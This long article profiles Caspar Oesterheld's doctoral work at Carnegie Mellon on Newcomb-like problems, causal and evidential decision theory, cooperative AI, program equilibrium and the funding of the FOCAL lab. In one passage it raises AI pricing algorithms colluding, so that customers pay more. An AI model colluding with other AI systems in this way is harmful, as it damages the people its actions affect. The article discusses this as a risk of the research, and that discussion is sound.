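# Decision theory and cooperative AI as a PhD topic: Caspar Oesterheld at Carnegie Mellon

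## The questions, the supervisor and the lab, up to 2023

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld did his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University under the game theorist Vincent Conitzer. He worked on decision theory, the study of which choices are rational, and on the game theory of AI systems that interact. Both lines of work go back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes. He has since joined Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, according to *Caspar Oesterheld*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

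### Newcomb's problem, and a game against a copy

The philosopher Robert Nozick was the first to publish Newcomb's problem, in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent arrives, a predictor with an excellent record has guessed what it will do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in the boxes.

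Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The act cannot affect the contents of the box, so taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome, conditional on choosing it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Given that the agent takes one box, it can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that it takes both, it can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Under EDT the agent therefore takes one box, and with these amounts it would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

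A Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, or on a copy of the agent choosing the same way. Copies come in through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs (the row player's first):

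| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting 3*q* + 1. Defecting is worth one unit more whatever *q* is, so CDT defects. Now suppose the opponent is an AI system trained in the same way on the same data, and let *p* be the probability that the two choose alike. EDT values cooperating at 3*p* and defecting at *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*, so it cooperates once *p* exceeds two thirds. Against an exact copy, it values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1. As with the predictor, the copy's move is correlated with the agent's but not caused by it.

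Hardly any human will ever play against a copy of themselves, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that people copy software all the time, and several customers may well send copies of one agent to act for them. They also complain that the philosophical literature has little to offer anyone who wants to build an agent that follows EDT, which does much to explain how the puzzle came to be studied in a computer science department. In October 2023, Oesterheld said on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about existential risk from AI, that one should cooperate with a copy, and that it was unfortunate that the theory of learning gives so little support for doing so.

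### Two AI systems meet

The standard tool for analysing games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The prisoner's dilemma, played once, has a single equilibrium, mutual defection, but many games have several. When two people walk towards each other on a pavement, for example, both keeping right is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping left. The definition does not determine which equilibrium players will or should reach, and this problem is called equilibrium selection.

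The usual remedy for the prisoner's dilemma is to repeat the game, but this runs into the same problem. Suppose each player values a payoff one round later at a fraction γ of the same payoff now, and cooperates until the other first defects, then defects forever. With the payoffs above, a player who defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round instead of a steady 3, so defecting gains nothing when γ is at least 1/3. Cooperation is then an equilibrium of the repeated game, but so is permanent defection, and the "folk theorems" about repeated games show that there is a vast range of other equilibria in between. Conitzer and Oesterheld also note that some games, such as nuclear war, are played only once.

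Oesterheld told AXRP that game theorists have said little about equilibrium selection because it looks intractable, and that someone who only wants to describe human behaviour can set the problem aside. But anyone building an AI system eventually has to choose a training method, which will favour some equilibria over others. People have also had generations to work out conventions, whereas two AI systems that meet for the first time may have none in common.

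This is the setting of cooperative AI, research on making interactions go well between AI systems whose goals partly conflict. In the case Oesterheld regards as central, two human parties, perhaps companies or governments, each build an AI system, and the two systems then interact in a situation where they can gain from cooperating but also have something to fight over. He works on this mostly because of existential risk. He gave AXRP a deliberately simple example in which states have the same kinds of disputes they have now, including those where one side brings up nuclear weapons, but AI systems make some of the decisions.

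Conitzer and Oesterheld use a version of the Traveler's Dilemma to argue that giving every AI system roughly the right goals would not be enough to ensure a good outcome. Two agents jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower number determines the overall quality, which is all humanity cares about. Each agent gets the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower number, or 2 if they tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9, but an agent that switches to 6 gets 10. The same incentive to undercut exists at every level above 0, and the only equilibrium is for both to pick 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. With more quality levels, the agents' goals can be made arbitrarily close to humanity's without changing this result.

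The example is neat, but it needs agents that move once and cannot talk or make binding commitments. Filan raised roughly this objection on AXRP, saying that in real life the parties would talk it over or set up some enforcement. Oesterheld mostly agreed, but replied that enforcement makes mutual cooperation one equilibrium among many. He added that in an asymmetric game different equilibria suit different players, so somebody still has to select one. The remaining problem is bargaining over which good outcome to have. This is less dramatic than the Traveler's Dilemma, but bargaining can also break down, including between nuclear powers.

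Filan's second objection was that one could build a capable, aligned AI and ask it to work all this out. Oesterheld conceded much of this. He expected AI to match or beat people at well-specified tasks, such as designing a faster algorithm for finding good equilibria in a three-player game, but he thought his own questions were more conceptual and lacked a clean specification. He also argued that skill does not protect an agent from a bad equilibrium, because everyone in it is already responding perfectly to everyone else. This second argument seems stronger, because it holds however good AI becomes at research, as long as training rewards an agent for responding well to whatever is around it.

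### A game theorist who publishes in philosophy journals

Oesterheld was writing about these questions before his doctorate. In June 2017 he set out to collect the rivals to CDT and EDT, including obscure, unpublished ones, in *A comprehensive list of decision theories* (Oesterheld, 2017), a page on his blog. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) followed in August and extends the argument about copies to distant civilisations. It starts from what Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality, the idea that you should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because your cooperating makes it likelier that they cooperate. Oesterheld argued that if the universe is large enough to contain civilisations with reasoners similar to us, then taking their values into account makes it likelier that they do the same for ours. The paper is on the website of the Center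 on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit research group. The group's *Overview* of the idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, lists later work on it and adds that the idea is not currently a priority for the group.

Only an unusual computer science professor would see a thesis in these questions. Conitzer's curriculum vitae, from about mid-2022, lists Oesterheld as a doctoral student since 2018, "working on decision markets, program equilibrium, and other aspects of decision theory". (Program equilibrium concerns players who submit programs that can read each other's source code.) Most of it records a mainstream career: a Carnegie Mellon doctorate in 2006 on the computational side of voting, more than fifteen years at Duke University, and well over a hundred papers on auctions, elections and the computation of equilibria. But Duke also made Conitzer a professor of philosophy in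 2015, and that year he published three papers in philosophy journals as sole author.

Those papers grew out of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, wiping her memory in between, and on waking she has to say how probable heads is. "A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists" is one of the papers. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. The paper argues against evidential decision theory, the theory that most directly recommends cooperating with one's own copy. Conitzer published it three years before he took on Oesterheld, who would cooperate with his copy, so he evidently did not require a student to agree with his answers.

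In September 2018 the US National Science Foundation began a three-year, $400,000 grant to Conitzer for a project in line with the same interests, "Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence". The title recasts the philosophical question of what to believe if you might be one of several copies as the engineering question of what to design the copies to believe.

Conitzer gives his reasons in a short statement on the page *Vincent Conitzer* of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. He expects AI systems to deal with each other more and more, with little chance for people to step in. If each stubbornly pursues its own objective, they may reach outcomes that are far worse for all of them than cooperation. Designers can, however, make AI agents fundamentally unlike human strategists, and he thinks researchers overlook this because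 they take themselves as the model. Intuitions about games, decisions and even beliefs are no longer reliable for such agents, and he wants philosophy's help with this problem. Between October 2021 and July 2022 he gave a talk titled "AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us" nine times. The hosts included several AI safety groups, but also a conference on security games and the University of Toronto's distinguished lecture series, so at least a speaker of his standing could find an ordinary academic audience for the topic.

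### The lab

In 2022 Conitzer moved from Duke to Carnegie Mellon, where he set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among advanced AI systems, gave FOCAL its first major grant, of $500,000, and the Center on Emerging Risk Research gave another $3 million. Conitzer lists both grants as starting in January 2022 and lasting three to five years. The $3 million is the largest sum for his own group in a list of grants that goes back to his first years as a professor, and the two together come to almost nine times the National Science Foundation award. That award had shown that the questions could pass a review panel for public funding, but a lab devoted to them needed donors who worry about catastrophe.

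Its programme appeared in 2023 as *Foundations of Cooperative AI* at AAAI, a large general AI conference. Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that game theory is the natural basis for the subject but needs new work at its foundations before it can describe advanced AI. They present routes to cooperation in order from familiar to strange, starting with repeated games, which any game theory textbook covers. The next is disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options and each checks that the other has really done so. Determining whether this can reach a good outcome is in general NP-hard, meaning that no one knows an efficient method that works in every case. The paper then discusses agents that are copies of each other, programs that read each other's code, and agents that do not know which copy they are. Conitzer had written about the last of these in 2015, and Oesterheld had written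 about copies in 2017.

Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge in the paper that the cooperation they aim to promote can be harmful. If two firms' pricing algorithms cooperate, they are colluding, and customers pay more. The two researchers reply that much of the same theory would also help someone who wanted to prevent cooperation. That is a fair reply, but it means the research does not itself favour good uses over bad ones.

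By October 2023 the lab had about one postdoc and five PhD students, according to Oesterheld on AXRP. Conitzer was the director, and Oesterheld, who hoped he was in the final stages of his doctorate, was assistant director. The lab did some philosophical work but was part of the computer science department, and students applied through the department. Oesterheld told listeners that the application was much like any other for a computer science PhD and that it was good to have a paper. He said it also helped to have worked with someone in the lab first, and mentioned the summer research fellows he had mentored at the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative.

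The biographies of two of the lab's students in Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) give some idea of whom the lab admits. Emanuel Tewolde came with two degrees in mathematics. Ratip Emin Berker came from Harvard with a joint degree in physics, chemistry and mathematics and a master's in computer science. Neither biography mentions philosophy. An applicant whose main strength is arguing about Newcomb's problem will probably need mathematics as well. A third fellow, Nathaniel Sauerberg, had been a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk and a visitor at FOCAL, which is nearly the path Oesterheld recommended, and was doing his PhD at the University of Texas at Austin.

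### Money for students since then

The founding grants were for a fixed term. The Cooperative AI Foundation's ran from 2021 to 2025, and its list of recent awards, updated in July 2025, shows no renewal but omits four grants from that year. The lab has continued anyway. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) still introduced him in February 2026 as a PhD student and FOCAL's assistant director. In two papers from later that year, *CoopEval* (2026) and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Conitzer and his students thank the Cooperative AI Foundation, Macroscopic Ventures and a fund of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both papers study language models in social dilemmas, a more experimental subject than most of the 2023 agenda. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* had two contributors on the Cooperative AI Summer Fellowship, so joint work before a doctorate remains possible.

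Students can also bring their own funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation started a PhD fellowship with the 2025 cohort, choosing 16 people, including Tewolde and Berker, from 177 applications. It offered this first cohort up to $40,000 a year for living costs, plus tuition if they had to pay it, and renewal for the length of the PhD as long as they kept working on cooperative AI.

The next round was more competitive and gave most fellows less money. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for 14 places. All fellows get budgets for expenses such as conferences and computing, but only "Scholars" from the top 1% of applicants (two or three people) get living costs, of up to $40,000 a year for at most three years. Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, open until 20 December 2026, again offers budgets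 for computing, conferences and wellbeing. A student should therefore plan on a department or supervisor covering living costs. One 2026 fellow, Matīss Apinis, tests how language models handle Newcomb-like problems and uncertainty about which copy they are. The others mostly work on negotiation, collusion, consensus-building and multi-agent learning.

The largest recent funding call was for established researchers and institutions as much as for newcomers. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered up to $10 million in June 2026, with part of the backing coming from ARIA, a British government research funder. Grants are capped at $300,000 in the lower tier and at $1 million in the upper tier, which is twice what the foundation gave to start FOCAL. The call asks for test environments for interacting agents, a science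 of agent networks, secure infrastructure and methods of oversight. A student of equilibrium selection could apply under infrastructure, which includes protocols for commitment, but a student who wanted to work out what an agent should do against its copy would have to present the work as something else. Applications closed on 9 August, and the foundation expected to announce the awards in the autumn.

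## Newcomb-like problems as published papers, 2021 to 2024

By 2021 philosophers had argued about Newcomb's problem for half a century. CDT agents make less money in it than EDT agents, but defenders of CDT usually reply that the predictor gave the CDT agents a worse pair of boxes and they made the best of it. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case where this reply fails because the CDT agent could leave without losing anything but pays anyway. They also wanted someone to collect the money. Defenders of CDT can dismiss Newcomb's problem as something nobody will ever face, but other people have a reason to set up a scheme that takes money from CDT agents.

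### The offer

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither, and cares only about expected money. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both know the rules, and both think her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer has no coin or other source of randomness that she cannot predict.

Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities, before he decides, that she predicted no purchase, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying a box cannot change yesterday's prediction, so a CDT agent uses these probabilities to calculate his expected profit. For the box more likely to contain money, this is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50,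 so he buys.

But the box he buys contains money only if the seller predicted his choice wrongly, which has a 25% chance. The seller therefore expects to make $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on the sale, and the buyer should expect to lose the same amount. An EDT agent uses the 25% probability from the start and declines to buy. The CDT buyer assigns the same probability as soon as he has paid, because he then knows which box he chose.

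Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer for $0.20. He cannot commit on Monday to declining on Tuesday, so he treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to forecast. He knows that he will buy a box, at an expected loss of $0.25, so he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. This is a Dutch book against CDT, of the kind Conitzer had used against EDT in 2015.

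### How far the causalists' replies succeed

The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens what would be the best reply, that nobody can predict a CDT agent well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least $0.05 from buying one of them, and she still expects to make $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about five cents. People seem to be at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. Anyone with the source code of a program that uses no randomness can predict it perfectly.

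A buyer who does have an unpredictable coin can avoid losing money on average. If he tosses it to pick a box, he has a 50% chance of getting $3 and gains $0.50 on average. But CDT never ranks tossing the coin strictly above buying the box that looks better, so an agent that breaks ties alphabetically also obeys CDT and loses money. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer take out a coin. Tossing then loses money, so the CDT buyer doesn't toss, and the original scheme works again.

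In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the paper's account of what CDT recommends. He prefers a version in which an option has to look best at the moment of choice, when the agent takes into account what the choice reveals. No option passes this test. An agent about to buy box 1 should expect it to be empty and want box 2, while one about to decline should expect both boxes to be full. The agent therefore stays undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20. If the seller can foresee it, there is no stable answer. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is then better than buying, but he could also understand the view that rationality gives no guidance here.

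Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right, so he disputes only the paper's claim that CDT implies it. His reply works well for a person whose dithering is hard to predict. It is much less useful to someone writing a program that other people can read, because the program has to output something.

Risk aversion can also lead a CDT agent to decline the offer. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, discusses a similar problem, the Frustrater, in which the agent can take one of two boxes or an envelope containing $40. A predictor puts $100 in the box it expects the agent to leave, or splits the money evenly between the boxes if it expects the agent to take the envelope. An ordinary CDT agent always values one of the boxes at $50 or more, so it never takes the envelope, but a sufficiently risk-averse one may. In Solomon's example, the agent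 squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. By that rule, a 50% chance of $3 in the seller's offer is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1, or −$0.25, so a buyer who thinks each box has only that chance declines. But risk aversion doesn't protect the buyer from a good predictor. A seller who is right 90% of the time can raise the $3 to $5, in which case the same buyer values a box at $0.25 or more after paying the $1, and the seller expects to make $0.50.

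Causalists can also dispute the significance of the Dutch book, since CDT agents are already known to change their minds over time. Before Newcomb's predictor has observed them, they would pay to commit to taking one box, and afterwards they take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that Newcomb's agent loses causal control over the contents of the box in between, while nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday in the Dutch book. This seems right, and in any case the single offer harms the agent without any second decision.

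Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves suggest the most promising repair. Instead of a single set of probabilities, the buyer could hold several, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the probabilities that are worst for it. This buyer declines to buy either box but still takes both in Newcomb's problem, where two boxes are better than one whatever the probabilities. A causalist can therefore keep the central principle of CDT by giving up the usual assumption that an agent has a single set of probabilities. The paper calls its offer "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", a claim that does not cover this revised version.

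In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) start from the idea that an agent facing Newcomb's boxes might be a simulation that the predictor is running to make its prediction. If so, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. Suppose the agent cares about the real agent's winnings and assigns probability *s* to being the simulation. Taking one box then gains *s* × $1,000,000 and costs (1 − *s*) × $1,000, so CDT favours it once *s* exceeds about 0.1%. The paper studies how far this reasoning extends to other problems.

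Oxford University Press, which publishes *The Philosophical Quarterly*, listed the 2021 paper in its "Best of Philosophy" for that year. Oesterheld has acknowledged that others had independently posted similar arguments online, one of them almost identical. The journal version added a worked-out Dutch book and answers to likely causalist objections. Its claim is modest, because a reader can accept that the CDT buyer loses money without accepting EDT, let alone any view about cooperating with distant civilisations.

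### Regret minimisation

In a 2021 paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, including Oesterheld, studied how reinforcement learning agents behave in such problems when they estimate the value of each action from experience. Such an agent can settle only on a policy whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows that policy. This condition is close to Schwarz's test. Declining the seller's offer does not meet it, so such an agent could not learn to decline reliably.

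The usual standard for learning in games is regret minimisation. Regret is how much worse a learner did than the best fixed expert or strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have done. On AXRP, Oesterheld gave the example of a chess novice advised by ten people, one of them a grandmaster. Over many games, a sensible learner should do at least about as well as if it had always followed the grandmaster. Formally, its average regret per round should go to zero. The comparison is with fixed experts because no learner can be expected to match a strategy that picks the winning lottery numbers after the draw.

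This standard causes problems when the environment can predict the learner. Suppose that in each round the environment puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes the learner will not take. A learner that alternates between the boxes gets nothing, but the left box had the dollar half the time, so in hindsight the learner should always have taken the left box. The textbook solution is to randomise and to assume that the environment cannot predict the outcome. Oesterheld found this assumption unsatisfying but acceptable.

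His main objection is a version of Newcomb's problem. The environment reads the learner's probability of choosing the left box, puts $1 million in each box for every 1%, and then adds $1 to the right box. Always choosing left therefore earns $100 million per round, while always choosing right earns $1. But regret is calculated with the contents of the boxes fixed, so the right box is always better by $1. A learner that chooses left with probability *p* has an expected regret of *p* dollars per round, and it can only bring this to zero by learning to choose right, which earns almost $100 million less per round than always choosing left.

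A committed causalist could accept this result, since it is two-boxing again. But the example shows that regret minimisation assumes the causalist view from the start. This matters for game theory because theorists sometimes justify equilibrium play by pointing out that if two regret minimisers converge, they converge to some form of equilibrium. Oesterheld objects that the definition of regret already contains the idea of responding to a fixed opponent, so the result gives that idea little independent support.

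### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer offer a different standard in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which appeared at TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. Abram Demski worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley where much of the informal work on decision theory happened.

In each round the agent faces a set of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It sees only that reward. The theory does not assume that there is a fact about what reward the other options would have given. The agent aims for the best reward in the current round and ignores effects on later rounds.

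This avoids a paradox that the 2021 offer illustrates. In a version with two options, A gives a certain reward of 1/2, while B gives 1 if the agent's program picks A on this problem and 0 if it picks B. An agent that knew every logical truth would know its own choice in advance, and whichever option it knew it would pick, the other would be worth more. So no agent can be logically omniscient and always choose what it knows to be best. A learner without randomness also cannot have low regret here, because the option it doesn't take always looks better by 1/2.

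The agent learns from a collection of hypotheses, which might be all the programs that run within some time limit. A hypothesis is like an expert in regret minimisation, except that with its recommended option it also gives an estimate of the reward. The hypotheses compete in an auction:

1. Each hypothesis bids its estimate, or all its virtual money if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its own estimate.
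3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent actually got.

Hypotheses that overestimate lose money whenever they win, so they soon cannot bid high. Among those whose estimates hold up, the one with the highest estimate wins. A good hypothesis might still go broke through early bad luck, so every hypothesis also gets an allowance. In the paper's example, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n*·*i*²) in round *n*. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, so the agent never permanently rules one out. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which limits how much bad hypotheses can influence the agent.

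The auction is one way to meet the paper's criterion, which has two parts. First, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward in the long run. Second, the agent must have grounds for ignoring any hypothesis whose estimates exceed its own infinitely often. It must have tested the hypothesis by doing what it recommends, and over those tests the running total of rewards minus the hypothesis's estimates must fall without limit.

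In the reduced offer, the hypothesis "take A, which pays 1/2" is always exactly right, so no test can count against it. The agent's own estimate must therefore be at least 1/2 in all but finitely many rounds, and since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn 1/2 on average. B pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent has to take A almost all the time. The same argument proves the general theorem that if some option guarantees a certain reward in each round, and a hypothesis in the collection can identify the option and the amount, the agent will earn at least that much on average. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that such agents avoid Dutch books in the limit and learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

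The auction takes barely longer than running the hypotheses, whereas logical induction, an earlier MIRI theory about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, needs an enormous amount of computation. But all the theory's guarantees concern the long run. An agent that meets the criterion may do badly for any finite time, and because of the allowance it will never stop occasionally following terrible hypotheses. Oesterheld pointed out on AXRP that advice can only be tested by taking it, whereas a forecaster's record can be checked without acting on the forecasts. Having to test advice this way is tolerable for small repeated bets but rather alarming for decisions about war.

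### Playing against a copy

Suppose two identical agents of this kind play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, with the payoffs divided by 4 to fit the scale. Mutual cooperation then gives each agent 0.75, and mutual defection gives each 0.25. The hypothesis "cooperate, for 0.75" gets back what it bids, because the copy cooperates too. "Defect, for 1" would be right if the other player cooperated, but whenever it wins one agent's auction it also wins the other's, so both defect and it gets 0.25. "Defect, for 0.25" is accurate but always outbid. The agents therefore learn to cooperate without any assumption about what a copy would have done otherwise, whereas regret minimisers in the same game have to learn to defect.

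However, this result can fail if the agents differ even slightly. A hypothesis can then base its recommendation on something only one agent observes, such as the colour of a pixel in its camera image. That agent can defect while the other cooperates, and receive the full payoff of 1. Oesterheld told AXRP that the agents in his experiments generally learned to defect, although their hypotheses were fairly simple, and that he did not know whether cooperation could arise without tuning the agents to be exact copies.

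The paper proves a folk theorem for agents that need not be copies. They can converge to roughly any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. In the original payoffs, each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies, at 3 each, but so does a pattern in which one player always cooperates and the other defects every second round, which gives them averages of 1.5 and 3.5 respectively. The proof also uses agents built to coordinate their play so that when one tests a more optimistic hypothesis, the other is punishing it. The theory thus shows that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, whereas regret minimisation rules cooperation out. It does not predict cooperation, because it leaves open which of the possible patterns the agents will settle on, which is the problem of equilibrium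 selection.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

Researchers around MIRI already had their own answer to Newcomb-like problems. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, an online discussion, Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have committed to before observing anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced functional decision theory in 2017 as an umbrella term for such approaches.

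In the 2023 interview, Filan asked whether some of Oesterheld's work was a roundabout way of reaching functional decision theory. Oesterheld said it might be, but that these theories are "not fully specified, especially in these multi-agent scenarios". An ideal agent of this type would have every useful commitment built in, but when a game has several equilibria, it is unclear which commitments those are. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy had complained more broadly on AXRP in 2021 that nobody had fully formalised updateless decision theory.

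Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* discusses one of the gaps. A functional decision theorist needs to know what would happen if the agent's algorithm gave a different output. But an algorithm's output is a mathematical fact, so this means asking what would follow if something impossible were true. Kocurek notes that even the theory's creators admit they have no satisfactory account of this. The 2023 paper doesn't need one, because its criterion refers only to rewards the agent has actually received. The clearest gain from the academic form is probably that the paper has a definition others can check an algorithm against and theorems they could refute.

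This meant giving up the updateless idea. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects that the agent, on seeing the million, will leave the $1,000 in the other. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 and nearly always finds the million. Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, describes the intuition behind the theory as judging a way of behaving by how well it serves the agent. By that standard, leaving the $1,000 is rational.

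An agent that meets the 2023 criterion cannot learn to do this. The hypothesis "take everything you can see, and expect that much" is correct in every round. By the theorem about guaranteed rewards, the agent must earn that amount on average, so it must take both boxes almost every time. A good predictor will foresee this and leave the second box empty, and the agent will collect about $1,000 a round. EDT does no better here, as Oesterheld and Conitzer conceded in 2021.

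## Cooperation between AI agents as game theory, 2019 to 2026

Oesterheld considers it a very hard philosophical question how an agent should act if others can read its mind. His game theory papers mostly avoid this question and instead study what program a person should submit when the other players' programs can read it. Nobody is reading the person's mind, so the ordinary tools of game theory apply. On AXRP in 2023, he called this trick surprisingly successful.

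### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program, which receives the source code of the other programs and then picks a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each of two players can either take $1 (defect) or give the other player $3 (cooperate).

Oesterheld told AXRP that the idea dates from about 1984 and that researchers have reinvented it roughly three times since. The early papers all describe the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable even though the game is played only once.

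Two people who write this program independently must produce exactly the same text for their programs to cooperate. If one of them types an extra space, or writes "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate", the programs differ and both defect. Andrew Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that even a comment in the code would have the same effect.

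One remedy is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. The proof is easy when the opponent is a reformatted copy of the program. Critch showed that a related kind of program can achieve cooperation even if it only searches proofs up to some fixed length. But proving anything about what a large neural network will do may be impossible in practice.

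Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. Without the ε, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With it, the chain of simulations continues until one program hits the ε case and cooperates, and every program further up the chain copies that move. The chain ends with probability 1, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 99 if ε is 1%.

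To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose the opponent submits a program that cooperates with probability *p*. It cannot behave differently in the simulation, because it receives the same input there as in the real game. The ε program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the opponent's expected payoff is

(1 − *p*) + 3(ε + (1 − ε)*p*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

Against the ε program, constant defection pays 1 + 3ε and constant cooperation pays 3. As long as ε is at most 2/3, no program does better than one that always cooperates, so cooperation is stable. A small ε is still preferable because the ε program gets only 1 − ε against a constant defector, since it sometimes gives away $3 for nothing. But a small ε requires a long chain of simulations, which Filan found wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a compiler could detect the pattern and skip most of the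 work.

Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the ε program can also cooperate with programs built on other principles, such as the one that looks for proofs. If the proof-based program cooperates, the ε program will too, either outright or by copying. The proof-based program can prove this, so it cooperates. Two programmers can therefore choose different methods without consulting each other, which is much closer to what one would want in practice than requiring their programs to match down to the spaces.

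Filan also complained that the program cooperates even with an opponent that always cooperates, scoring 3 when it could have scored 4 by defecting. Oesterheld replied that tit-for-tat, the well-regarded strategy of copying the opponent's last move in a repeated game, does the same. To do better, a program would have to work out what its opponent would do if the program defected, even though it may not. Functional decision theory has no good account of such counterfactuals, so the outside perspective does not remove the philosophical problems entirely.

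### Three players and a shared source of randomness

If the 2019 program has to simulate two opponents, it may run forever when ε is below 1/2, because each run then starts more than one new run on average, 2(1 − ε) to be exact. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive.

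Suppose all programs read the same public list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, each program plays its opening move. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on the list with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on until a number below ε comes first. All the simulations stop at that number. The program then has a complete history of simulated play and can respond to any of it, as if the players were in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round.

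Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs of this kind with the shared list. The programs can sustain in equilibrium any payoffs that the players could achieve together, provided each player gets more than the others could hold them to by punishing them.

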